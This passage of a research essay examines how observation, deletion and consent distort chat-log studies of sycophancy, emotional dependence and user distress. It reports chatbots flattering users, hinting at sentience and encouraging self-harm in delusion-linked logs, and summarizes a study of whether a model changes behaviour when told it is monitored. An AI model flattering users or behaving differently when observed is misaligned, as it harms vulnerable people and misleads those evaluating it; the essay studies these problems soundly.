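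This failure can be explained without an observer effect, since many users would presumably have preferred the more agreeable replies even if they had all rated the model in complete privacy. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabeled versions of a chatbot about a personal situation. One version was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged the user's views. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

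Ratings are not the only cause of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traced a small open model, SmolLM3, through its stages of training. On one set of test questions, the model validated the user in 81% of replies after learning from example answers, and in about 76% after the preference training that followed. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would favor, on 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Selecting the replies it scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. The effect of ratings seems to depend heavily on the other signals a company combines them with.

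### A three-week experiment with sycophantic chatbots

A log can't show what would have happened if the same person had talked to a less flattering chatbot. To find out, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,400 US adults and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a group that didn't use a chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks.

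At the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

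Cheng and colleagues later analyzed the logs of 1,015 participants, containing 95,405 messages. They counted how often people asked the chatbot to interpret, judge, decide or write something for them. Such requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic version, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the neutral one. The share for the sycophantic version also rose over the three weeks. The similar figures for the first two versions suggest that people hand over more judgments to a chatbot that takes a side, whether it agrees with them or not.

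Researchers who work with ordinary logs have to infer from the text whether the chatbot was sycophantic. In this experiment, the researchers set the chatbot's behavior themselves, so they knew which group each conversation belonged to even if the user disguised an essay or hid a quarrel. They also assigned users at random, so one version was unlikely to have needier users than another.

The participants knew they were in a study, though. They had consented, were paid, and chose their topics from a list of 16. The researchers had based the list on situations in which the user was considering an unwise step or had taken one, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each conversation had to last at least seven turns. Cheng and colleagues note that people behave quite differently in experiments than in private, so the 5.4% is a poor estimate of how often users hand over decisions at home.

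The difference between the groups is more trustworthy, because everyone knew about the study and nobody was told which version they had. If all the participants were equally guarded, their caution would largely cancel out of the comparison, but it could still shrink the effect. People who expect a researcher to read about their marriage may describe a milder problem than the real one, and a chatbot can do less damage by agreeing with someone about a mild problem. Sycophancy might have larger effects than this experiment could detect if people used the chatbot for longer or told it their worst secrets.

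### The chatbot's half of the log

The chatbot writes about half of every conversation, and its replies may also depend on signs of observation. If a prompt mentions researchers, monitoring or evaluation, a model trained on human writing may reply more carefully because it associates those words with a careful style. This can happen even if the model has no awareness of being observed and no wish to impress anyone.

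Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, tested this with GPT-5.2. In each of 100 sessions, four copies of the model spent ten rounds debating whether AI is conscious. The instructions varied across five groups of 20 sessions. The researchers measured how much vocabulary variety (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) grew between the first round and the last.

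| What the instructions said | Growth in variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|
| University researchers are monitoring and evaluating you | 24.9% |
| You are being monitored and evaluated (no observer named) | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is monitoring and evaluating you | 22.2% |
| Nobody is monitoring you | 20.6% |
| University researchers are the audience, but nobody is monitoring you | 17.7% |

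The five groups differed overall (p = 0.031). After correction for multiple comparisons, only the groups in the first and last rows differed significantly from each other, by 1.05 standard deviations. The more important comparison, between sessions with researchers monitoring and sessions with nobody monitoring, was not significant. Calculated from the published averages, that gap is about 0.65 standard deviations. With 20 sessions in each group, a study would detect a true effect of that size only about half the time, even without the correction. The result therefore leaves open whether monitoring has an effect.

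The researchers also report that two runs of the experiment agreed almost perfectly, with averages matching to a tenth of a percentage point in three of the four groups. Separate runs of 20 sessions that vary this much would rarely agree so closely, so it is hard to treat the second run as independent confirmation.

Message length gave a clearer result. Messages for an audience of researchers averaged 1,239 characters, against about 1,200 in the other groups. This difference of roughly 3% was highly statistically significant but would hardly matter to a reader. Neither measure concerns sycophancy. The tone of the messages didn't differ significantly between the groups.

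If models do respond to such cues, the cues are more likely to distort tests than ordinary logs. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo put a "CRITICAL NOTICE" about observation in the model's instructions, and a test prompt may contain similar hints that someone is grading the answers. Someone asking about a quarrel with a roommate rarely mentions an observer. A service's standing instructions about monitoring would also usually be the same for all users, so they couldn't explain why Claude was more sycophantic about relationships than about other subjects.

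The two kinds of cue can be hard to separate in a test. Language models that answer surveys in place of people tend to give socially approved answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) reports that this tendency weakened on most questions when the researchers asked what a third person would say. The new wording may have made the prompt look less like an evaluation, or it may have left the model with no user to agree with. The student who says a friend wrote her essay changes her prompt in much the same way, so a franker reply wouldn't show which cue had mattered.

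## Studying distress and emotional dependence through chat logs

A usage log alone can't show whether someone who confides in a chatbot every night was already lonely or is growing lonelier because of the chatbot. To learn more, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab combined an automated analysis of ChatGPT conversations with a user survey and a randomized trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole project, and *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in more detail.

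### Conversations, a survey and a trial

To find emotional content, Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers, each a question about the conversation for a language model to answer. Five broad classifiers checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. If a relevant one came back positive, the system ran narrower classifiers, which checked, for example, whether the user was seeking support or whether the chatbot had used a pet name. The team ran the classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text.

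This part of the research focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. The team compared randomly chosen voice users with "power users", who were among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users triggered every classifier more often. But among about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the majority rarely or never triggered most classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half their conversations.

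In mid-November 2024, some users from both groups saw an 11-question pop-up survey, and the team received 4,076 responses. Only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend or found talking to it more comfortable than talking to people face to face. Those who called it a friend also had more emotional conversations, although the team could check this for only about 400 people.

The researchers enrolled 2,539 US adults in the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants received a special ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with friends and family from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use each from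 1 to 5.

On average, participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but socialized slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so either change could have had another cause, such as the holidays. People who used ChatGPT more had worse results on all four measures. Fang and colleagues found that a participant whose daily use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.10 points higher on dependence and 0.03 points higher on loneliness, after accounting for starting levels. These differences are small. The researchers also didn't control how long people chatted beyond the daily minimum, so lonelier people may have chosen to chat more.

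With usage time held constant, both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than the text group, though these advantages faded among heavy users. Participants who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their topics freely.

### What people in each part knew

The platform users were having ordinary conversations. Phang and colleagues describe how they protected these users' privacy but don't mention telling them about the study. The users had no reason to think anyone was counting the pet names in their chats, though some may have worried about OpenAI reading them.

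Survey respondents chose to answer questions about their relationship with ChatGPT inside ChatGPT, so they knew OpenAI would see their answers. OpenAI linked the answers to an internal user identifier and, for power users, compared them with the classifier results. The paper does not mention asking respondents to consent to that link, so they may not have known that OpenAI would compare their answers with their conversations. The questions may also have made some respondents more self-conscious in later chats.

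The trial participants were far more aware of being studied. They had agreed to share their conversations, answered a questionnaire every day and stood to earn $100 for finishing. They used ChatGPT for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, which suggests that many were just doing what the study required. Someone who talks about a treasured memory because it was that day's assigned topic isn't necessarily turning to the chatbot for comfort.

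The rules for finishing the trial could also have removed guarded or troubled people. The researchers excluded participants who averaged fewer than 10 messages per session, and someone who didn't want researchers reading about their life might well have written less than that. The researchers also excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row, which could easily happen to someone in a crisis. More than 60% of those who enrolled are missing from the final results, and we don't know how many left for either reason.

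### When the parts agree or disagree

Heavy users had more emotional conversations both on the platform and in the trial. The platform users didn't know about the study, so awareness of it is unlikely to have caused that pattern. The agreement between the two groups is much weaker evidence of how common emotional conversations are, because both groups could have been holding back from OpenAI.

The match between the survey and the conversations has a similar weakness. A man who is embarrassed by his attachment to ChatGPT might deny on the survey that he considers it a friend and also avoid affectionate language in his chats. His survey answers and his chats would then match, but both would understate his attachment.

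The platform analysis and the trial gave different results for voice. In an initial sample of 398,707 platform conversations, most classifiers were 3 to 10 times as likely to trigger in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, text conversations had the most emotional content. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice, which would raise the platform figure even if voice itself had no effect. The trial avoided this selection bias by assigning participants at random.

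But an observer effect may have contributed to the trial result. Fang and colleagues suggest that text users disclosed more because typing is more private than speaking, especially in public. A participant who had to talk to ChatGPT every day might have had a roommate within earshot, but when using the platform by choice could have waited until the roommate went out. The researchers didn't record where people were when they chatted, so they couldn't test this explanation.

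Conversation length can also make one group look more emotional than another. In the trial, Phang and colleagues counted a conversation as positive if any message triggered a classifier, so a long conversation had more chances of a false alarm. As a check, they calculated how likely a random selection of K messages from the conversation would be to include a positive one:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

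N is the number of messages checked, m is the number that triggered the classifier, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in a 100-message conversation and K is 10, the conversation scores 0.1 instead of 1. With this adjustment, the heaviest users scored somewhat lower relative to the others, but the overall pattern held.

### OpenAI's weekly estimates

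In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

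With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. The three groups overlap, so their totals can't be added. The two suicide figures also use different definitions. The share of users covers only explicit signs of possible planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

News coverage sometimes dropped the qualifications. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that 0.15% of users "express suicidal intent", but OpenAI had counted conversations with signs of *potential* planning or intent. The count could include a novelist's draft if the system misclassified it as a real account.

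OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its definitions, its methods or users' behavior changed. No newer estimates for all users seem to have replaced them. If new ones appear, any of these changes could account for a difference of a few hundredths of a percentage point.

### Why small errors matter in rare categories

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. People who keep quiet add a second error:

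flagged share = p·r·s + (1 − p·r)·f

Here p is the share of users who would have such a conversation in private, r is the probability that such a conversation remains in the data, s is the share of those conversations that the classifier recognizes, and f is the share of all other users it wrongly flags. For simplicity, the formula assumes that all other users remain in the data.

Suppose that 1,500 of a million weekly users (0.15%) would write about suicidal plans in private, and that the classifier recognizes 80% of those who do write. The following figures are invented:

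| Users who write about their plans | Other users flagged by mistake | Correct flags | False flags | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,500 | 0.05% | 1,200 | about 500 | 0.17% |
| All 1,500 | 0.1% | 1,200 | about 1,000 | 0.22% |
| 750 | 0.05% | 600 | about 500 | 0.11% |
| 750 | 0.1% | 600 | about 1,000 | 0.16% |

The last estimate is almost exactly right, but most of the people it counts have no suicidal plans, and it leaves out 900 of the 1,500 who do. False flags can also hide a change in behavior. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of people without plans, and half of the people with plans stopped mentioning them, the estimate would drop by only about a quarter, from 0.22% to 0.16%.

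The same errors would hardly matter for a common use such as help with writing. If 300,000 of the million users asked for such help, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others would add only 700 people.

### Reasons for undercounting and overcounting

Some people who are thinking about suicide are too ashamed to write about it, even to a chatbot. Others may fear a visit from the police, not knowing that OpenAI has said it doesn't refer self-harm cases to law enforcement. People also use euphemisms, which a classifier can miss.

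Deletion could lower the estimates too. OpenAI leaves deleted chats out of its general usage statistics but doesn't say whether it left them out of these estimates.

Chat logs can also overstate users' distress, because people write novels, song lyrics and role-play about suicide, and ask for advice about friends. Phang and colleagues instructed their classifiers to ignore the story when a user wanted help with fiction. That instruction helps only if the classifiers can identify fiction, and it could also make them miss a person who describes real feelings through a character.

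People may also tell a chatbot things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, parents or best friend. Her chat history revealed these thoughts, which her therapist's notes would not have. Her case fits the evidence that people are often more candid with a computer, although one case can't show how common this is.

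Such candor could make comparisons between chat logs and surveys misleading, though it doesn't make OpenAI's count of distressed users too high. If users disclose suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT twice as often as they would to an interviewer, the same people will seem more distressed in its logs than in a survey. Someone who compared the logs with a national survey might then wrongly conclude that ChatGPT attracts distressed people or makes its users more distressed.

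Chat logs probably undercount people with suicidal thoughts considerably, because shame and fear of intervention keep some of them from mentioning those thoughts. It is less clear whether OpenAI's published percentage is too low, because conversations flagged by mistake could equal or outnumber the people missed. Outsiders can't judge this because OpenAI didn't publish how many conversations its system flagged correctly or how many it should have flagged but missed.

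### Logs from people who report harm

Broad samples contain few severe cases, and researchers need long histories to see how someone's condition changed. *DelusionEval* (2026), a paper on chatbot behavior linked to delusions, argues that general chat-log datasets don't capture vulnerable users' long conversations and emotional dynamics.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues sought out 19 people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did, and collected their chat logs. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some people exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months.

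A language model labeled each message using 28 categories. It labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting that the chatbot was sentient. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, for example by restating a user's idea and adding that it had historic importance. On average, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romance might keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved might both talk longer and become romantic.

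The most valuable information in these logs is the order of events. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. A classifier would have been right to label an early conversation as fiction, but it might have given a later one the same label if it lacked the history, and so missed the delusion. The logs also show that after users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

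At least three participants felt they were being watched but kept confiding in the chatbot, as did the Claude users who described plots against them. One of these participants, who later died by suicide, believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and wrote to the chatbot about needing to kill the company's employees.

Two of the researchers read every message that the model had labeled as suicidal or violent. They agreed with 69 of 81 suicide labels, but only 82 of 133 violence labels. They couldn't read all the other messages, so they may have missed some suicidal or violent ones.

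None of these figures can show how often chatbots harm people. Moore and colleagues started with people who reported harm and kept only the logs that showed delusions. The 15.5% is the share of messages within those logs. The logs can still show in detail how harm develops in these conversations.

The study has no comparison group either, so it can't show which features are warning signs. Flattery was very common in these logs, but it might be nearly as common in the logs of people who came to no harm. Moore and colleagues say their categories describe what happened to the participants and shouldn't be used to decide whether a conversation is delusional.

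Relying on volunteers also filters out some kinds of cases. People usually join a support group or answer a call for accounts of harmful experiences only after they recognize that something went wrong. Someone who still believes the chatbot has revealed a new law of physics is unlikely to do either unless a relative steps in. Participants may also have deleted or withheld embarrassing parts of their chats, and the researchers note that such logs often don't contain a person's whole history.

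Researchers can reach a few more people by accepting reports without logs, including those from friends and relatives. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 first-hand and second-hand reports and rated 102 of them (55%) as involving delusions. That percentage does not measure the share of chatbot users who become delusional. Relatives may be more likely to report a dramatic delusion than a slow withdrawal from friends.

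### Parents and partners

Teenagers' chats with ChatGPT can now trigger alerts to their parents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that since August 2026 the company has automatically moved users to a teen version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18. Parents with a linked account can receive an alert about possible self-harm. OpenAI now also sends alerts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violent threats, and Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says that alerts will also cover disordered eating.

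These alerts may save lives, but they also give a teenager who doesn't want a parent to know a reason to avoid the subjects that welfare researchers most want to study. Parents can't read the linked account's conversations, so a teenager might keep asking about homework and friends but not mention food or self-harm. The log would then look like that of a fairly untroubled person.

This could even reverse a comparison between two groups. For example, a study might compare 10,000 teenagers with linked accounts to 10,000 without. Worried parents are more likely to link accounts, so 4% of the first group might be thinking about self-harm, against 2% of the second. If a quarter of those at risk in the linked group write about it, and three-quarters of those in the other group do, the logs will contain 100 teenagers with linked accounts who wrote about self-harm and 150 without. An analyst might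 conclude that parental controls reduced self-harm by a third, when teenagers in the linked group were twice as likely to be thinking about it.

The alerts can have this effect even if they don't work. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) described a report that found failures in the system. A teenager who expects an alert may stay silent even if the system would never have sent one, so neither parents nor researchers learn of the distress. Others may write *because* a parent could find out, if they want help but can't bring themselves to ask for it. This audience effect would add real cases of distress to the log.

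Adults can be watched by a partner who shares their account or checks their phone. Suppose a woman's husband reads her messages and controls her money. She might want to ask a chatbot whether his behavior is abusive, or how to leave safely. If he would punish her for asking, she has good reason not to type the question on her phone, and her chat log might contain only requests for recipes and help with a work email.

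No study seems to have measured how many conversations are missing for this reason, and most ways of collecting logs would miss her. If she deletes the chat after asking her question, a donated history won't include it. She may also be unable to donate, since exporting her data could leave a file or an email for her husband to find.

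## Ways to estimate and reduce the distortion

A researcher who knows how many conversations are missing from a dataset can work out how wrong a figure could be, even without knowing what those conversations contained. Let e be the share of all conversations that are missing, and q the share of the remaining ones that are sensitive. At one extreme, none of the missing conversations are sensitive, and at the other, all of them are, so:

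(1 − e)·q ≤ true rate ≤ (1 − e)·q + e

If 20% of conversations are missing and 1% of the rest are sensitive, the true rate is between 0.8% and 20.8%. The range is always as wide as the share of conversations that are missing, so collecting more conversations of the same kind doesn't narrow it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits the economist Charles Manski with proposing this approach in 1989 and recommends it as a starting point because it assumes nothing about why data are missing. The statistician William Cochran had tried the same idea on surveys in 1953. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), he gave it up because the results were often so conservative.

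Still, a wide range can be enough to answer a broad question. OpenAI's 2025 study put self-expression at 2.4% of ChatGPT messages. If the study left out only users who had opted out of training, and they sent 7.1% of all messages (the share of users who had opted out in the British survey), the true figure would be between 2.2%, if none of their messages were self-expression, and 9.3%, if all of them were. Self-expression would be a small part of ChatGPT use even at the upper end of that range.

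Narrowing the range requires assumptions about the missing conversations. If they were just like the others, the true rate in the first example would be 1%, but that is hard to believe of chats that people chose to delete. A more cautious assumption is that missing chats are at most five times as likely to be sensitive as the others. The upper limit is then 0.8% + 20% × 5%, or 1.8%. If missing chats are also at least as likely to be sensitive as the others, the lower limit rises to 1%. The factor of five can't be derived from the data, so researchers should also report the limits for other values. With a factor of ten, the upper limit is 2.8%.

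Trends are harder to estimate. If the measured rate rises from 1% to 1.2% while 20% of chats are missing in both months, the same assumptions put the true rate between 1% and 1.8% in the first month and between 1.2% and 2.2% in the second. These ranges overlap, so the true rate could have fallen, unless there is reason to think that people deleted the same kinds of chat in both months.

These calculations cover chats that people wrote and then deleted or withheld, but not chats that people never wrote. If the woman with her father's painkillers decides not to ask about them, she adds nothing to e, even if a company counts every deletion.

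### Randomizing the notice

A chatbot company could learn about the questions users don't ask by varying how prominently it tells them that people may read their chats, and checking whether they write differently. Without such variation, the effects of awareness are very hard to study. *Beyond Screen Time* (2026), a study of phone app logs, acknowledges that its participants knew software was recording them and that its data can't be used to estimate how much this changed their behavior.

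In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five companies reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini's interface warned users about it. Christakis recommends a standard notice in every chatbot. A company that adopted one could test its effect by first showing it to randomly chosen accounts. Some users would see the current interface, some a line of small print under the text box, and some a prominent banner. Another group could see a banner of the same size about something else, such as the chatbot's mistakes, to check whether any banner puts people off.

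*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a similar design for a different purpose. In that study, 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a sycophantic chatbot, in four groups that differed only in the banner above the chat. As the title indicates, warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. An experiment on review notices should therefore measure what people type as well as how they feel about the notice. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compared a chatbot presented as a passing stranger with one presented as a companion that would get to know the user, but measured only perceptions.

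The company would compare topics, wording, deletions and departures between the two groups. It should count sensitive conversations per account assigned to each group, because their share of all conversations can stay the same while their number falls. For example, 100,000 accounts with the current interface might have 500,000 conversations, including 10,000 sensitive ones, while 100,000 accounts with the banner have 400,000, including 8,000 sensitive ones. The sensitive share is 2% in both groups, but the banner group has 2,000 fewer sensitive conversations. To check for disguised questions, the company could see whether more users in the banner group ask on behalf of "a friend". It could also count how many users switch to temporary chats or stop using the service, though it couldn't see whether they went to a competitor.

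Only a large service could detect a small effect. If the banner reduced the share of sensitive conversations from 2% to 1.8%, an experiment would need about 73,000 conversations per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more conversations, because those from the same person tend to be similar.

Users may misremember whether they saw the privacy banner. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 97.8% of people who had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI remembered it, but 29.5% of a group who had seen no such label also reported seeing one. The company should compare everyone assigned to each group, because the people who remember the banner may be the ones who were already worried. It should also keep the banner out of the model's input. Otherwise the chatbot might reply differently, and users might be reacting to its replies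 instead of the banner.

If the banner group wrote about fewer sensitive subjects, the company would know that the added prominence caused the drop. It would not know how many such conversations people would have had in private, because every group already has some awareness of being observed. Users without the banner may have read the privacy policy or a news story, or may share an account with a sister. If 2% of conversations were sensitive without the banner and 1.6% with it, the share in private could be 2.1% or 4%.

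Finding no difference would be even harder to interpret. People might not care about reviewers, might not have read the banner, or might already have been holding back as much as they would. The effect could also fade, so a company that ran its experiment for only a week could mistake a brief reaction for a lasting one. In a field experiment on household electricity, people who received five postcards reminding them that they were in a study used less power, but the effect disappeared once the postcards stopped.

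### Indirect questions about avoided and deleted chats

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about chats that no log contains. For example, they could ask, "In the past month, have you decided not to ask a chatbot something because a person might read it?" But people who hide things from a chatbot may also hide them in a survey. Two methods let respondents answer without revealing anything definite about themselves.

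In a randomized response survey, each person flips a coin in private before answering. Those who get heads say yes regardless of the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. About 50% of all respondents therefore say yes because of the coin. If 55% say yes in total, the other 5 points come from the honest half, and 5 out of 50 is 10%. In general:

estimated share = 2 × (share who say yes) − 1

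Of every 55 people who say yes, only 10 have held back a question, so a yes reveals little about the person who gave it. But the method depends on people following the coin. If a tenth of those who get heads are unwilling to say yes untruthfully, the share of yes answers drops from 55% to 50%, and the estimated share of people who held back a question drops from 10% to zero.

A list experiment does not need a coin. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I have used a chatbot to plan a meal", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have deleted a chat so that nobody would read it". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.1, an estimated 10% have deleted a chat for this reason. *Hidden Topics* (2026), which used list experiments to study the opinions of AI models, added a placebo to some lists, meaning an extra statement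 that should leave the count unchanged. The count stayed the same in all three models. This check would be useful with people too, because a change in their counts would show that the longer list was itself affecting the answers.

Both methods protect respondents by adding noise, which makes the estimates much less precise. The following table assumes that the true share is 10%, that everyone follows the instructions, and that counts in the list experiment have a standard deviation of 1:

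| Method | 95% margin of error with 1,000 respondents | Respondents needed for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.9 points | About 900 |
| Randomized response | 6.2 points | About 9,500 |
| List experiment | 12.4 points | About 38,000 |

The loss of precision from indirect methods can outweigh the gain in honesty. If 10% of people had held back a question and a third of them denied it when asked directly, a direct survey would give an estimate of about 7%. That 3-point error is about as large as the typical random error in a randomized response survey of 1,000 people. Indirect methods are worth using when researchers expect many people to lie and can survey a very large sample.

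They protect privacy well because researchers never see a chat or learn what any one person did. But they estimate how many people held something back, not how many conversations are missing. They also rely on people's memory of their own chatbot use, and the donors Cheng and colleagues studied often misremembered theirs.

### Asking for chats after people have written them

As with donated histories, asking for consent after a conversation ends can't affect what the person wrote. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Two of the three groups could edit their transcripts afterwards. The researchers then asked these participants if they would also share the unedited version, and all of them agreed.

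Such complete agreement is unlikely for ordinary chats. These people had already consented to a research interview, and those in the editing groups knew beforehand that they could revise it. Someone asked to hand over a private conversation about a marriage or an illness has not already agreed to take part in research.

When participants edited their transcripts freely, the transcripts ended up with slightly more identifying details than before, because some participants used the opportunity to elaborate. A few changed their answers. When software highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements, participants removed 41.2% of them, with no significant loss in the quality of their answers. Replacing the name of a school district with "local school district" hardly affects an analysis of topics. Such replacements protect people's identities but don't help someone who is embarrassed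 by the subject itself.

Some people will refuse, but researchers can count the refusals. If a company sampled 1,000 conversations and the writers of 300 refused, e would be 30%, and researchers could calculate the bounds from that. Refusals probably aren't random. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg had 157 people judge descriptions of chatbot studies. The participants were less willing to join a study about medical advice than one about movie recommendations, so refusals could make health questions look rarer than they are.

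Anonymity affected people's willingness the most. People were less willing if their chats would be stored indefinitely rather than for two months. They were more willing if researchers promised to notify them of later uses, let them opt out or ask them to opt in. The effects of these three promises did not differ significantly, though some participants wrote that they wanted a choice. Participants were judging hypothetical studies. Researchers could recruit more people by promising full anonymity, but they may be unable to keep that promise because a long conversation can identify its writer even without a name.

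When people donate labels instead of text, as Cheng and colleagues arranged, researchers can learn less about each person. Donors still have to trust whoever runs the labeling tool, but less if the software labels chats on their own computers. Researchers also have to choose their categories in advance. If they later wanted to know how many people had disguised a question as a friend's, they would have to go back to the donors.

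Researchers can also survey people and link the answers to their chats. This could show whether people who report avoiding certain subjects really write about them less. It can also show how people who decline to donate their chats differ from those who agree. In one survey of chatbot users, 237 of whom donated their chats, respondents who reported disclosing more to chatbots were more likely to donate. The donated chats would therefore make users look more open than they are, while researchers usually worry about losing the most revealing material. A linked record reveals more than either part alone, so people need to agree to the link itself. The survey could also make them more careful in later chats, so the safest comparison is with chats they wrote before it.

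### Reporting what is missing

All of these calculations are easier if researchers report how much they left out. *Exposed* (2025), a study of tracking on websites, does this fairly well. Its scans worked for only about half of the sites participants visited, but those sites accounted for more than 75% of visits. It also reports excluding a small group of participants with no recorded activity, and notes that people who knew about the monitoring may have avoided some sites, which would make its estimates of tracking too low.

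A study of chat logs could follow this example by stating every reason for exclusion and how many users, conversations and messages it removed. All three counts matter because a rule that removes 5% of users could remove 20% of messages. The study should also say when the researchers drew the sample, since users keep deleting old chats. It should state in which direction each exclusion probably shifts the results, and account for overlaps between exclusions. Someone who opted out of training may also have deleted chats, and adding the two totals would count those chats twice.

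Publishing how many people opt out or delete chats is probably the remedy that takes the least work, and it poses almost no threat to privacy as long as the counts cover large groups. A company may still be reluctant to publish these numbers for commercial reasons.

A company could also count deleted chats by topic before erasing them. Suppose users deleted 2,000 of 10,000 conversations, and a classifier found 80 sensitive conversations among those they kept and 60 among those they deleted. The company could then report that 1.4% of all conversations were sensitive. Without the count from deleted chats, it would know only that the rate was between 0.8% and 20.8%. It would publish only the totals, with random noise added to protect people in small categories. No chatbot company seems to publish such figures.

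People who delete a chat usually want the company to stop using it. Most respondents in the British survey expected deletion to take effect at once, so an analysis triggered by the delete button would violate that expectation. A better method would be to classify every conversation soon after it ends, add the result to a daily total, and keep no label attached to the account. Deleting the chat would then erase the text without changing the total. Companies already keep more revealing information, such as safety scores, which Christakis found may persist for seven years. Companies should still tell users about the totals and let them refuse, and Christakis recommends separate controls for analytics, safety and training.

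Christakis also proposes that companies keep chats for the same length of time whether or not the user allows training. This would remove the bias that arises at Anthropic because chats are deleted sooner when users opt out. Another proposal, Sealed Mode, would give people a clearly labeled place to discuss sensitive subjects such as health, with no training on their chats and as little human access as possible. Users might write more frankly there, but researchers would see less of what they wrote. That tradeoff seems worthwhile if the mode leads people to ask questions they would otherwise not ask, and the company could still report how many conversations took place in it.

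### Valid measurement and consent

Studying people without telling them may be the most accurate way to observe ordinary behavior, because people who don't know about a study can't adjust to it. Asking for consent may also bias the sample, since those who refuse may differ from those who agree. If software reduces the chats to a few totals, it is hard to identify anyone who has been hurt, and a company could argue that its privacy policy already allows research.

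But people can be wronged without being hurt. Someone who confides in a chatbot has an interest in deciding who else learns about it, even if the reader is kind and discreet. Permission buried in a policy that few people read is weak evidence that they made that decision. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, respondents gave uses of their chats an average appropriateness rating of 37.6 out of 100 across all the cases, well below the midpoint. They rated uses only slightly lower when nobody had informed them, but with ratings this low overall, that doesn't show they were comfortable with secrecy. Ratings were not detectably lower when respondents were informed than when they were asked for consent, which fits Alzughbi and colleagues' finding that promising notice raised willingness about as much as promising choice.

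Secrecy can also distort later measurements. If users discovered a hidden study, some would stop confiding in the chatbot, and others might stop trusting all privacy promises, even honest ones from other companies. No one seems to have measured these effects after a secret chatbot study was discovered. The fall in Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures suggests people might react this way, although government surveillance is more frightening than research.

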